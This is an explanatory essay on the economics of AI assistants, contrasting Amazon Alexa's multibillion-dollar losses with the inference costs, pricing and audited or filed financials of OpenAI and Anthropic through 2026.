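# Why voice assistants lost money, and whether assistants built on language models will too

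## What these assistants are and how such a business makes or loses money

A voice assistant is software that answers short spoken commands, such as a request for a timer or a weather forecast, by matching them to a fixed set of functions. Amazon's Alexa, which runs on its Echo speakers, is the best-known example. Newer assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of text. These models produce an answer piece by piece.

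Alexa was popular but unprofitable. Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, and by 2024 there were more than 500 million Alexa-enabled devices in the world, according to Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Each request costs the provider money and may bring in none, so an assistant can lose money on every user, and more users then mean larger losses.

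OpenAI had a version of this problem with paying customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions*, reported a post in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed the losses on much heavier use than the company had expected. The question is whether Alexa's losses came from something particular to voice assistants or from economics that assistants built on language models share. The answer matters to more than the companies' shareholders, because revenue, and investment made in the hope of revenue, pays for the computing and safety work behind the most advanced AI models.

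### How a command, a chat and an agent's task work

Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's head scientist for Alexa, described how Alexa handles a spoken command in Amazon's *How our scientists are making Alexa smarter*. Software on the speaker detects the wake word, usually "Alexa". The speaker then sends the audio that follows to Amazon's data centers, where speech recognition turns it into text. Another program converts the text into an intent, a structured label such as "weather forecast" and a place. Amazon calls each of Alexa's functions a skill. Salesforce's *Get Started with Alexa* explains that a skill registers the intents it can handle and includes sample phrases that help Alexa route requests to it. The skill supplies the answer, and a speech synthesizer reads it aloud.

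Prasad counted more than 30,000 skills in this fixed set, but Alexa could do little with a request that no developer had foreseen. Commands were short and went through the same few steps each time, so each one needed only a modest amount of computing.

A chatbot has no such list of functions. Its language model composes a new reply at each turn of the conversation. The model works in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. It processes the tokens of the question (input) and generates the tokens of the answer (output). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this process inference, in which a model applies what it learned in training to a new input. A provider pays for training before it has its first customer, then pays for inference every time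 someone asks a question. The cost of inference varies. Some models generate "reasoning" tokens before they answer, and OpenAI bills developers for these as output even though they don't appear in the reply, so a two-line answer can be expensive.

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading their results. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from fixed workflows, in which a programmer sets the steps in advance. In an agent, the model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires that the system act with little or no human oversight.

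This loop is what makes agents costly. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems and found that an agent's task consumed about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. The main reason is that the agent software sends the entire history of the task back to the model at every step. If each step adds k tokens to the history, then n steps require the model to process

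k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1)/2

tokens of input. Fifty steps of 2,000 tokens each leave a history of 100,000 tokens, but the model will have processed 2.55 million along the way. Providers can store and reuse earlier input at a lower price, a technique called caching. Bai and colleagues found that input dominated the cost even so.

### From Siri to agents

Between 2011 and 2016, four technology companies released voice assistants that answered users for free. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011. Microsoft released Cortana in April 2014, Amazon released Alexa with the first Echo that November, and Google released Google Assistant in May 2016.

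ChatGPT was also free when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and Altman says the company had no business model in mind. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman told a meeting that December that OpenAI could not continue without a way to pay for the product, and the company tested prices of $20 and $42 a month before choosing $20. Altman said this was not a rigorous pricing study. The $20 Plus plan began in February 2023 and the $200 Pro plan in late 2024.

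Agents became consumer products in 2025, when OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. On December 2, 2026, the company opened its personal agent, Dots, to Plus subscribers, according to Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿！OpenAI扩大Dots开放范围* (2026). OpenAI had set the price of Plus when people used ChatGPT for short chats, but the plan now included an agent that works in long loops.

### The profit formula

One formula covers all of these businesses:

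**profit = N × (r − q × c) − F**

N is the number of users, r is the revenue the average user brings in per year, q is the number of queries (or commands, or tasks) the average user makes per year, and c is what the provider spends on computing to answer one of them. The part in brackets is the contribution per user, which is revenue minus the costs that rise with use. F is fixed cost, which is spending that does not depend on use in the short run, such as research staff, model training and computing contracts that the company cannot cancel.

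The table applies the formula to three imaginary businesses, each with 10 million users and fixed costs of $500 million a year. All the numbers are invented for easy arithmetic.

| Invented figures for one year | Free speaker assistant | Flat-fee chatbot | Agent billed by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per user (r) | $2 | $240 | $300 (200 tasks at $1.50) |
| Queries or tasks per user (q) | 2,000 | 3,000 | 200 |
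| Cost of each (c) | $0.002 | $0.03 | $1.00 |
| Contribution per user (r − q × c) | −$2 | $150 | $100 |
| Profit | −$520 million | $1,000 million | $500 million |
| Profit if each user's use triples | −$600 million | −$800 million | $2,500 million |

The speaker assistant has by far the cheapest queries, but it is the only one of the three that loses money on each user at the starting level of use. It loses $2 per user before fixed costs such as engineers' pay, so adding users increases the loss, which would be $540 million with 20 million users. The chatbot and the agent break even when their number of users reaches F divided by the contribution per user, which is about 3.3 million for the chatbot and 5 million for the agent.

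Profit responds differently to more use per person than to more users. Each extra question to the chatbot costs three cents and brings in no revenue, so a subscriber's contribution shrinks with use and reaches zero at 8,000 questions a year, or about 22 a day. The agent's provider keeps 50 cents from every task, so its contribution grows with use. Heavier use raises profit only where one more query brings in more than its cost, c.

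GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform for software developers, changed its pricing for this reason. Its coding assistant, Copilot, had grown from a helper inside the code editor into an agent, and GitHub (2026) said that a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the user the same amount. The company had been absorbing much of the difference. It called the arrangement "no longer sustainable" and switched to billing by use, which means customers cannot know the bill in advance. Bai and colleagues found that one run of an agent could use up to thirty times as many tokens as another run on the same problem, and that the models were poor at predicting their own token use.

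Average revenue per user also depends on how many users pay. Sina reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, so about one in twelve pays. If only one in twelve of the imaginary chatbot's users paid the $240, r would fall to $20, and the average user could ask only about 670 questions a year before the contribution turned negative. Meanwhile, use per person is rising. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have had it.

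In a flat-fee business, heavy use can lower the contribution per user and still raise profit, provided that it keeps enough people paying. People who rely on a product are probably less likely to cancel it, which would raise retention, the share of new users who are still active after a given time. If a million people join every year and 80% of users stay from each year to the next, N levels off at 5 million. If only half stay, it levels off at 2 million. Finding out whether heavy use raises profit in practice would take data on real subscribers.

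### Where the revenue can come from

The possible sources of r differ mainly in how closely they follow use. A company earns the margin on a device only once, at the sale. Amazon generally sold Echo speakers at or below cost, so later earnings had to make up any loss. If a company sells a speaker for $20 less than it cost to make and then earns a contribution of $5 a year from it, recovering the loss takes four years, and many owners may have stopped using the speaker by then.

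A company can sell a device cheaply and make up the money through its other sales if using the device leads people to buy things. Amazon's Kindle e-reader works this way, since its owners go on to buy ebooks. Setting a kitchen timer with a voice assistant doesn't lead to a purchase, however often people do it. Commissions, which a shop pays to the assistant's provider for a sale, are limited in the same way because most questions are not about buying anything.

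Advertising revenue can grow with the number of answers, as it does for a search engine, if users tolerate the ads. Smart speaker users did not, and Amazon restricted the ads, according to Kanebridge News. A screen has more room than a spoken reply for an ad beside the answer, which is one reason to expect a different result for chatbots.

A subscriber pays the same amount however much they use the assistant, whereas billing by the token or by the task brings in more revenue as use rises. Anthropic reports that some customer service companies charge only for the cases their agent resolves. Their revenue then grows with the number of resolved cases, and they bear the computing cost of the unresolved ones.

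### The kinds of evidence

Company accounts are the firmest evidence on totals, because auditors check the annual figures, but they are coarse. Amazon (2026) splits its results into North America, International and its cloud business, AWS, with no line for devices or Alexa, so the figures for Alexa's losses come from internal documents that journalists obtained and outsiders cannot audit. Usage records show what people did, not what they remember doing, but the company chooses which records to publish. OpenAI's data on deepening use, for example, cover only individual plans. Survey results depend heavily on the wording. Carpenter (2022), in *Alexa, why is your department shrinking?*, cited a 2020 survey in which 2% of respondents regularly used voice shopping, while Amazon told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop. Both can be true, because the first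 figure counts regular use and the second counts any use. Cost measurements can be exact about tokens, but outsiders see only the prices providers charge, not what providers spend. That uncertainty affects estimates such as one by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported by Caswell (2026) in *'The math doesn't work'*, that heavy ChatGPT and Claude subscribers get far more computing than they pay for. Market trials and before-and-after comparisons are better evidence of cause and effect, but they usually concern one product over a short period in which other things changed too. Economic models are only as good as their assumptions, but they are useful for showing which assumption a conclusion depends on. Statements and documents from inside the AI companies are often the only evidence of why a decision was made, and they deserve most trust when they run against the speaker's interest, as Altman's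 remark about the $200 plan did.

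## Company accounts of the voice assistants

Bloomberg Businessweek, Business Insider and the Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents on Alexa's finances between 2021 and 2024. Google, Apple and Microsoft publish no accounts for their assistants, and much less has leaked from them, so the evidence is mainly about Amazon.

### What Amazon lost

The Journal's total of more than $25 billion in losses for 2017 to 2021 includes Kindle e-readers as well as Echo speakers, according to Quartz's *Alexa is losing Amazon billions of dollars*. Windows Central also lists Fire TV sticks and Ring video doorbells. The Journal reported losses of more than $5 billion for 2018 and more than $6 billion for 2019, which leaves about $14 billion for 2017, 2020 and 2021, or an average of just under $5 billion a year. These figures show no sign that the business was moving toward profit.

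Business Insider's documents cover 2022. According to Silicon UK's *Amazon Alexa Labelled ‘Colossal Failure’*, a group called Worldwide Digital, which included Alexa and Amazon's streaming service Prime Video, lost $3 billion in the first quarter of that year. Business Insider blamed "the vast majority" of the loss on Alexa and reported that the hardware team was on pace to lose $10 billion over the full year. Fortune (2024) later put the 2022 loss at $5 billion, which fits the earlier years better. The $10 billion was a projection and may have covered a wider set of costs.

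| Period | Reported loss | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | More than $25 billion | All devices, including Echo, Kindle, Fire TV and Ring |
| 2018 | More than $5 billion | All devices |
| 2019 | More than $6 billion | All devices |
| First quarter of 2022 | $3 billion | Worldwide Digital, including Alexa and Prime Video |
| 2022, projected | About $10 billion | The hardware team |

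Alexa's own loss could be smaller or larger than the $25 billion total for devices. Other devices also lost money, which would make Alexa's share smaller. But the Journal reported that Kindle and Ring were profitable, and if the total includes their profits, the remaining products together must have lost more than $25 billion.

### Selling speakers cheaply

Amazon sold Echo speakers at or below cost to get them into as many homes as possible. It expected people to get used to talking to Alexa and then ask it for things Amazon sells, such as household goods or music subscriptions. According to an internal document quoted by Silicon UK, Amazon wanted to "make money when people use our devices", not when they buy them.

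Competition with Google pushed prices down further. Reuters' *Amazon Echo vs. Google Home* (2018) reports that both companies cut the price of their smallest speakers from $50 to as little as $29 during the 2017 holiday season. ABI Research, a market research firm, estimated that the parts cost about $31 for Amazon's Echo Dot and $26 for Google's Home Mini. Before shipping and overhead, Amazon therefore lost about $2 on each Dot sold at $29, while Google made about $3 on each Mini. Google also gave the Mini away to people who bought its Pixel 2 phone.

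Each company had a reason to keep its prices low. A household that owned one company's speaker was less likely to want the other's, and the company that raised prices first would lose customers to its rival. Amazon later discounted further, selling the Dot for $19.99 on Prime Day, its annual sale.

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, was asked about this pricing at a congressional hearing in July 2020. According to TechYes, he said that Amazon did not lose money on the Echo at its list price, but that on promotion "it may be below cost". Amazon sold many devices on promotion, and the discounted Dot was the best-selling product in its online store during the 2017 holidays.

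### Downstream impact

The devices business could justify these losses with an internal Amazon measure called downstream impact, which GeekWire describes as a financial value for a product based on how much its buyers go on to spend across Amazon's other businesses. A speaker that lost $20 would be worth selling if its owner then brought in $30 of profit elsewhere at Amazon.

The reasoning is sound if the device causes the spending, as the Kindle does with ebooks. Likewise, a Ring owner may pay for a video storage subscription that nobody would buy without the doorbell. The Echo's link to spending was much weaker because few people shopped by voice. An Echo owner who ordered detergent on a phone might well have done so without the Echo. To measure downstream impact correctly, Amazon had to subtract what customers would have spent anyway. That amount is hard to estimate because people who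 buy an Amazon speaker are probably keen Amazon customers already.

Some of the effect was probably real. Techsponential's *Amazon Devices Did Not Fail Due to DSI* (DSI is Amazon's abbreviation for the measure) is an industry analyst's reply to the Journal. It argues that regular Echo users are more likely to use the services in Prime, Amazon's paid membership, and that Prime members spend much more at Amazon than other customers. But Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?*, which draws on Business Insider's reporting, reports that the extra spending by Echo owners did not cover the costs.

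To cover a loss of $5 billion a year, Amazon would have needed roughly $10 of extra annual profit from each of the 500 million Alexa-enabled devices that existed by 2024. In 2025, it reported operating income of $29.6 billion on North American sales of $426.3 billion, a margin of about 7%. At that margin, each device would have had to bring in about $144 a year of purchases that its owner would not otherwise have made. The true figure could be lower, because an additional order costs Amazon less than an average one and some of the $5 billion loss came from devices without Alexa. It could also be higher, because the loss was spread over fewer Alexa devices before 2021.

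The measure had another weakness, which the Journal's investigation brought out: two teams could take credit for the same spending. Suppose that a household buys an Echo and a Fire TV stick, and that Amazon loses $30 on each. The household then joins Prime, which earns Amazon $40 after costs. Both teams count the $40 as downstream impact. (All the amounts are invented.)

| | Echo team | Fire TV team | Both teams added up | Amazon as a whole |
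|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on devices | −$30 | −$30 | −$60 | −$60 |
| Profit from Prime | +$40 | +$40 | +$80 | +$40 |
| Result | +$10 | +$10 | +$20 | −$20 |

Each team can show that its device pays for itself, yet Amazon loses $20 on the household. With 10 million such households, the teams would report a combined gain of $200 million while the company lost $200 million, and both teams could argue for selling more devices. Amazon could correct the error by splitting the $40 between the teams, leaving each with a $10 loss. If the household would have joined Prime without either device, neither team should get any credit, and Amazon loses the full $60.

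GeekWire reports that Amazon used downstream impact to justify the $25 billion in losses, which implies that the company calculated those losses before counting any downstream value. Profit from the extra spending that the devices caused appears in other parts of Amazon. The devices therefore cost the company as a whole somewhat less than $25 billion, though outsiders can't tell how much less.

### The discount was a small part of the loss

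Low speaker prices, the best-known cause of the loss, can explain only a small part of it. *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?* (Anand, 2021), published in Bloomberg Businessweek, describes Amazon planning documents dated 2018 to 2021, and Business Insider's *Amazon is reportedly spending billions of dollars* (2021) summarizes their financial figures. In 2018, Amazon projected a loss of $5 per device in 2021 and hoped to make $2 per device by 2028. The documents also include a projection of $4.2 billion in fixed costs for 2021, and more than 10,000 people were working on Alexa.

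At a loss of $5 per device, Amazon would have lost $5 billion in one year only if it had sold a billion devices, twice the number of Alexa-enabled devices in the world by 2024. If it sold a hypothetical 50 million in a year, it would lose $250 million, or 6% of the projected fixed costs. The 2018 projection may have been too optimistic, given how deep the later discounts were. But even a loss of $20 per device would total $1 billion on 50 million sales, less than a quarter of the fixed costs.

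Amazon hoped for a profit of $2 per device. At that rate, it would need to sell 2.1 billion devices a year to cover $4.2 billion.

Most of the loss, then, seems to have come from the cost of building and running Alexa, which brought in too little revenue to cover it. In the profit formula, the number of users (N) was very large, but the contribution from each was too small to pay for fixed costs (F) of more than $4 billion. More users would not have solved this, and Amazon did not expect many more. Anand reports that an internal analysis in 2020 found that the smart speaker market had "passed its growth phase" and would expand by only 1.2% a year.

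Any assistant, including a chatbot, risks losing money if it has a large fixed cost and too little revenue per user. If selling speakers at a discount had been the main cause of Alexa's losses, chatbots would avoid the problem because they have no speaker to sell.

### From no deadline to job cuts

Amazon could run losses of this size for years because, as Windows Central reports, the devices business had no timeline for making a profit. Windows Central also reports that the staff grew to more than 15,000. Xataka On's *The Amazon Echo Is Dying of Success* describes a special rule that let the devices division lose money because its vision was long-term. Bezos also took a close personal interest in Alexa, which Popular Science, citing Business Insider, calls his "pet project".

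Andy Jassy, who had run Amazon's profitable cloud business, replaced Bezos as chief executive in July 2021 and began to review what each business cost. In November 2022 he told employees in a memo that Amazon was eliminating jobs in its Devices and Books businesses. The New York Times reported that the largest share of about 10,000 job cuts would fall on the devices business. Jassy attributed the cuts to the economy and several years of rapid hiring. He did not mention Alexa's losses, and he listed Alexa among the projects that Amazon had "conviction in pursuing".

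The cuts then spread through the company. Amazon announced 18,000 job cuts in January 2023, and Jassy announced 9,000 more that March. These cuts fell across many businesses, so they reveal less about Alexa than the cuts within devices do. Amazon stopped selling its Halo fitness wristbands and Glow, a video-calling device for children that lost money on every unit. In November 2023 it cut several hundred more jobs in the Alexa division while moving resources to generative AI (Fortune, 2023). The unit was still shrinking three years later, when Quasim (2026), in *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit*, reported another round in October 2026.

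Cuts of this size could not have closed the gap alone. Even if the projected fixed costs of $4.2 billion all went on staff, they would come to $420,000 for each of 10,000 people, so cutting 500 jobs would save $210 million a year, or 5% of the total. *Alexa's survival hinges on you buying more expensive Amazon devices* (Ars Technica, September 2025) reported that the older Alexa still did not make money. By then Amazon was counting on Alexa+, a version built on language models, to change that.

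### Google, Apple and Microsoft

Google Assistant and Siri were about as popular as Alexa. Business Insider estimated that Google Assistant had 81.5 million American users in 2022, Siri 77.6 million and Alexa 71.6 million, according to Silicon UK. The companies differed in how they hoped to earn back the cost of their assistants.

Like Amazon, Google sold speakers cheaply and hoped to profit later. It hoped some of that profit would come from data about what people buy. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so an assistant could also be worth its cost if it kept people using Google's search engine. That benefit is as hard to measure as downstream impact, and in 2022 Google appears to have decided that parts of the Assistant were not worth their cost. Engadget's *Google is reportedly shifting its focus to hardware at Assistant's expense* relays a report that the company was investing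 less in Assistant for cars and for other makers' devices. Google's car software was then approaching $1 billion in revenue, compared with $257.6 billion for the whole company in 2021. Voicebot's *Google’s Hardware Ambitions Will Shrink Assistant Investment* suggests that the Assistant's weak direct revenue made it an easier target for cuts. Google declined to comment, so its reasons are unknown.

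Apple treated Siri as a feature of devices it already sold at a profit. The price of an iPhone includes Siri, so Apple does not need Siri's users to buy anything else. Apple publishes neither Siri's cost nor its effect on sales, but invented numbers can illustrate the economics. If Apple earns $300 on each phone and spends $2 a year for four years running Siri on it, Siri covers its running costs when about one buyer in 38 chooses the iPhone because of it. Apple can't easily tell which buyers those are, but it gets its money at the sale, even if the owner uses Siri only for timers. Apple took the same approach to its speaker, the HomePod. Reuters reported that analysts thought Apple meant to profit from the $349 device itself and to sell more Apple Music subscriptions at $9.99 a month.

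Microsoft had the weakest position because people mostly wanted a voice assistant on a phone or in the kitchen, and it had no successful phone or speaker of its own. Cortana came with Windows. Microsoft closed Cortana's phone apps in 2021 and the Windows app in 2023. The closures show that the company no longer thought Cortana worth running, but not how much it lost, because it never published what Cortana cost.

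Apple had the safest business model of the four companies because it did not depend on what people did with the assistant after buying the device. Only a company with a profitable device to sell can use this model.

### Alexa as a bet on a new platform

Techsponential disputes the Journal's explanation. It argues that Amazon built Alexa mainly as a bet that voice would become a new computing platform, as the smartphone had, and not mainly for downstream impact. A platform's owner can take a share of app sales, sell advertising and subscriptions, and favor its own shop. Amazon had depended on other companies' phones to reach its mobile customers, so it had much to gain from owning the next platform. Such a bet requires heavy spending before the company knows whether the platform will succeed, and low prices are a sensible way to get established first. Amazon's cloud business also began as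 a gamble and succeeded.

Techsponential argues that the bet on voice failed because speech is a poor way to choose products and Alexa never got an app store that could earn money. In its view, Amazon's mistake was to keep selling speakers cheaply after this had become clear. If the Echo Dot had been profitable at $99, Techsponential writes, it would not have mattered that people used it only for timers and jokes. Techsponential thinks Amazon should have accepted the risk that higher prices would end Alexa's growth.

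The platform argument explains Amazon's willingness to keep losing money better than downstream impact does. The 2018 plan accepted losses on devices for up to ten years, which makes more sense for a company trying to own a new platform than for one trying to sell more household goods. Both explanations could still be right. Amazon may have started Alexa as a platform bet and, once the bet had begun to fail, defended the spending each year with downstream impact figures that involved double counting.

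The proposed remedy, higher prices, is less convincing. A Dot that sells for $99 and contains $31 of parts leaves $68 before shipping and other expenses. To cover $4.2 billion of fixed costs, Amazon would have to sell about 62 million of them a year. At the end of 2017, a research analyst quoted by Reuters estimated that only about 35 million smart speakers of all brands were in use worldwide. Google was also selling a similar speaker for far less. Apple charged a profitable price for the HomePod, but *Leaked Internal Amazon Docs Show Users Quickly Tire of Smart Speakers* (Ted, 2022) notes that the speaker struggled and that Apple discontinued it in 2021. Higher prices could have worked only if Amazon had also cut the Alexa team to a fraction of its size.

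Amazon has defended the strategy without giving figures. In the statement that GeekWire printed in full, a spokesperson said that the devices organization had "established numerous profitable businesses" and that Amazon looks at how its businesses help each other grow, which is the idea behind downstream impact. The spokesperson did not name Alexa as one of the profitable businesses or dispute the $25 billion. Dave Limp, who ran the devices business until 2023, told Silicon UK that Amazon was "as committed as ever" to Echo and Alexa. Amazon objected more strongly to Bloomberg's documents, calling many of the numbers outdated or inaccurate. But when Business Insider asked about the $4.2 billion and the 10,000 staff, Amazon said only that it does not break out such data.

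### How reliable the leaked figures are

Leaked figures often change as other outlets repeat them. The headline of Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa on track to lose $10 billion this year* (2022) attributes the whole loss to Alexa, while the article attributes it to the devices unit that Alexa belongs to. Ted writes that Amazon lost $5 on every device in 2018. Business Insider and Voicebot's *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* (2021) both describe the $5 as a 2018 projection for 2021. Their version is more likely to be right because two outlets agree on it and it fits the plan to reach a $2 profit in 2028.

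The documents also have weaknesses. Some of their contents were old when they leaked. Amazon told Voicebot, for example, that a finding in a 2019 memo came from 2016. A unit's loss also depends on how the company divides shared costs, such as data centers, and on whether an ebook sale counts as revenue for the Kindle team or for the bookstore. Outsiders can't check either choice. People who talk to reporters may also have their own motives. Business Insider interviewed a dozen current and former members of the hardware team during a round of layoffs, when they were likely to be pessimistic about the business.

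The published accounts can't settle the question, because the loss is too small to stand out in them. A $5 billion loss on devices would equal about 6% of Amazon's 2025 operating income of $80 billion.

The best reason to trust the rough size of the losses is that separate leaks give similar figures. The Journal's total averages about $5 billion a year. Popular Science, based on Business Insider's reporting, gives a loss of almost $5 billion for 2018, and Bloomberg's documents put fixed costs at $4.2 billion for 2021. These figures came out through different reporters over three years, and they include a budget projection as well as reported losses. They support an estimate that the devices business lost several billion dollars a year, with Alexa as a large cause, but they are too rough to isolate Alexa's losses.

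## Company accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders know far more about OpenAI's and Anthropic's finances than they ever learned about Alexa's. In June 2026 the journalist Ed Zitron published the main figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public, and added its third-quarter results on November 2. Both companies sell access to language models, but in the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, not counting some of its costs, while Anthropic spent $1.03.

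### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

The dollar figures in this table come from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 100% |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 57% |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 147% |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 44% |
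| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 12% |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 160% |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver its product, which for OpenAI is mostly inference. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after that cost. OpenAI's was (13.07 − 7.50) / 13.07, or 43%, up from 28% in 2024. Software companies typically have gross margins of 60% to 80%.

Research and development cost OpenAI more than everything else combined. The company paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under this heading, and Zitron thinks most of that was for training models. Even without any research and development spending, OpenAI would still have lost $1.7 billion in 2025, or 13% of revenue. The same calculation for 2024 gives a loss of 26% of revenue, so the business of selling existing models was improving but still lost money.

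These figures are more reliable than the leaked ones for Alexa, but OpenAI has not published them itself. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgment until OpenAI publishes them.

### The computing cost of free users

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI's gross margin depends heavily on how it accounts for the computing that serves them. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) cite reports that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion served paying users. Reported marketing costs jumped from $300 million in all of 2024 to $2 billion in the first half of 2025, from which they infer that OpenAI counts the computing for free users as marketing. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

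The audited figures make that conclusion plausible. The research firm Sacra puts OpenAI's inference costs for 2025 at $8.4 billion, which is more than the company's $7.5 billion cost of revenue, so OpenAI must have booked at least $0.9 billion of inference elsewhere. Cost of revenue probably also includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, an earlier article on Zitron's site, puts that share at 20%, which would be about $2.6 billion. Adding the $4.5 billion for paying users gives $7.1 billion, which leaves little of the audited $7.5 billion for free users.

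One figure points the other way. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest computing supplier, charged only $527 million of its bill to sales and marketing. If the $3.9 billion or so for free users is in that line, other suppliers must have provided most of the computing. The inference is therefore likely but unproven, and it matters a great deal to the margin:

| Measure for OpenAI in 2025 | Costs subtracted from revenue | Margin |
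|---|---|---|
| Compute margin (October only) | Inference for paying users | About 70% |
| Gross margin from the audited lines | Cost of revenue | 43% |
| Gross margin in press reports | Inference for all users | 33% |
| Audited gross margin, adjusted | Cost of revenue plus $3.9 billion for free users | 13% |
| Operating margin | All operating costs | −160% |

Muppidi reports the 70% figure, up from about 35% in January 2024, in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*. It helps show whether subscriptions cover their own computing costs. But it leaves out free users, whom OpenAI has to serve if they are its main source of new subscribers. The 13% figure is the closest to the contribution in the profit formula, because the cost of serving free users rises with their use, however the accounts classify it.

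### Three figures for one year's loss

News reports put OpenAI's 2025 loss at $20.9 billion, $38.5 billion or $60.4 billion. All three figures come from the same accounts.

The smallest figure is the operating loss. OpenAI then recorded a $41.55 billion non-cash charge because investors' rights to convert their stakes into shares, and some related rights to buy shares, had become more valuable. Interest and other items reduced the loss by about $2.1 billion, bringing the net loss to $60.35 billion. OpenAI assigned $21.82 billion of the net loss to "noncontrolling interests", leaving $38.53 billion attributable to the company.

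Zitron wrote that the meaning of this last step was unclear, and Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* also said that the published figures don't explain it. In ordinary accounting, a noncontrolling interest is an outside owner's stake in part of a corporate group. Assigning a loss to outside owners determines who bears it but does not reduce it.

Zitron's headline says that losses grew nearly eightfold, which is true of the loss attributable to the company. But the operating loss grew 2.4 times, while revenue grew 3.5 times. The operating loss is the best of the three for judging whether assistants make money, because it excludes changes in the value of investors' rights.

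### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50% from the second, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that documents seen by the Wall Street Journal show an adjusted operating margin of −150% in the second quarter and −109% in the third.

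OpenAI's adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion between the two quarters, even though its margin improved. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion, but adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion. Over these six months OpenAI lost about as much as in all of 2025.

Comparing the new margins with the audited −160% for 2025 also makes them look better than they should, because adjusted figures usually leave out pay in shares. Sevilla and colleagues report that OpenAI awarded employees $6 billion in shares in 2025. Excluding that amount from costs, the 2025 margin would be about −114%. On this rough comparison, OpenAI's margin worsened in the second quarter of 2026, then returned to about its 2025 level in the third.

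OpenAI told investors that it ended September with a revenue run rate of roughly $50 billion a year. The run rate is a forecast that the latest sales will continue for a year. It is higher than third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, which is $40 billion, because the latest sales were above the quarter's average. The run rate doesn't include costs, and OpenAI expects to spend heavily for years. Sacra cites a Financial Times report that the company projected negative free cash flow totaling $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates after paying for buildings and equipment.

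### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was a charge for the rising value of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If a company borrows $1 billion this way and the shares it has promised later triple in value to $3 billion, it must record a $2 billion loss, even though the shares rose because investors think the company is worth more.

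The operating loss for the half year was only $693 million, and Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. The table compares the two companies' latest quarters, with Anthropic's adjusted dollar results calculated from its margins.

| | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
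| Adjusted operating result | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion | About +$2.2 billion | About +$2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |
| Unadjusted operating result | – | – | +$974 million | −$567 million |

Anthropic had a $567 million operating loss in its third quarter but a positive adjusted margin, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company's program for matching employees' donations accounted for $2.0 billion of the quarter's costs. The other excluded costs, roughly $1.1 billion, are mostly share-based pay.

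Leaving out the donations is reasonable, since they have nothing to do with the cost of running Claude. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But leaving out pay in shares is not reasonable, because a company that stopped granting shares would have to offer more cash or lose staff.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the cash flow that Anthropic is profitable, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it expects its losses to continue. Both positions are defensible because Anthropic's operating result is so close to zero that whether it is a profit or a loss depends on which costs are counted. OpenAI's loss is so large that it would remain a loss whichever costs were counted.

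### Compute efficiency

Anthropic also publishes what it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by computing costs in the same period. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that this ratio rose from 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Computing costs therefore went from exceeding revenue to less than half of it.

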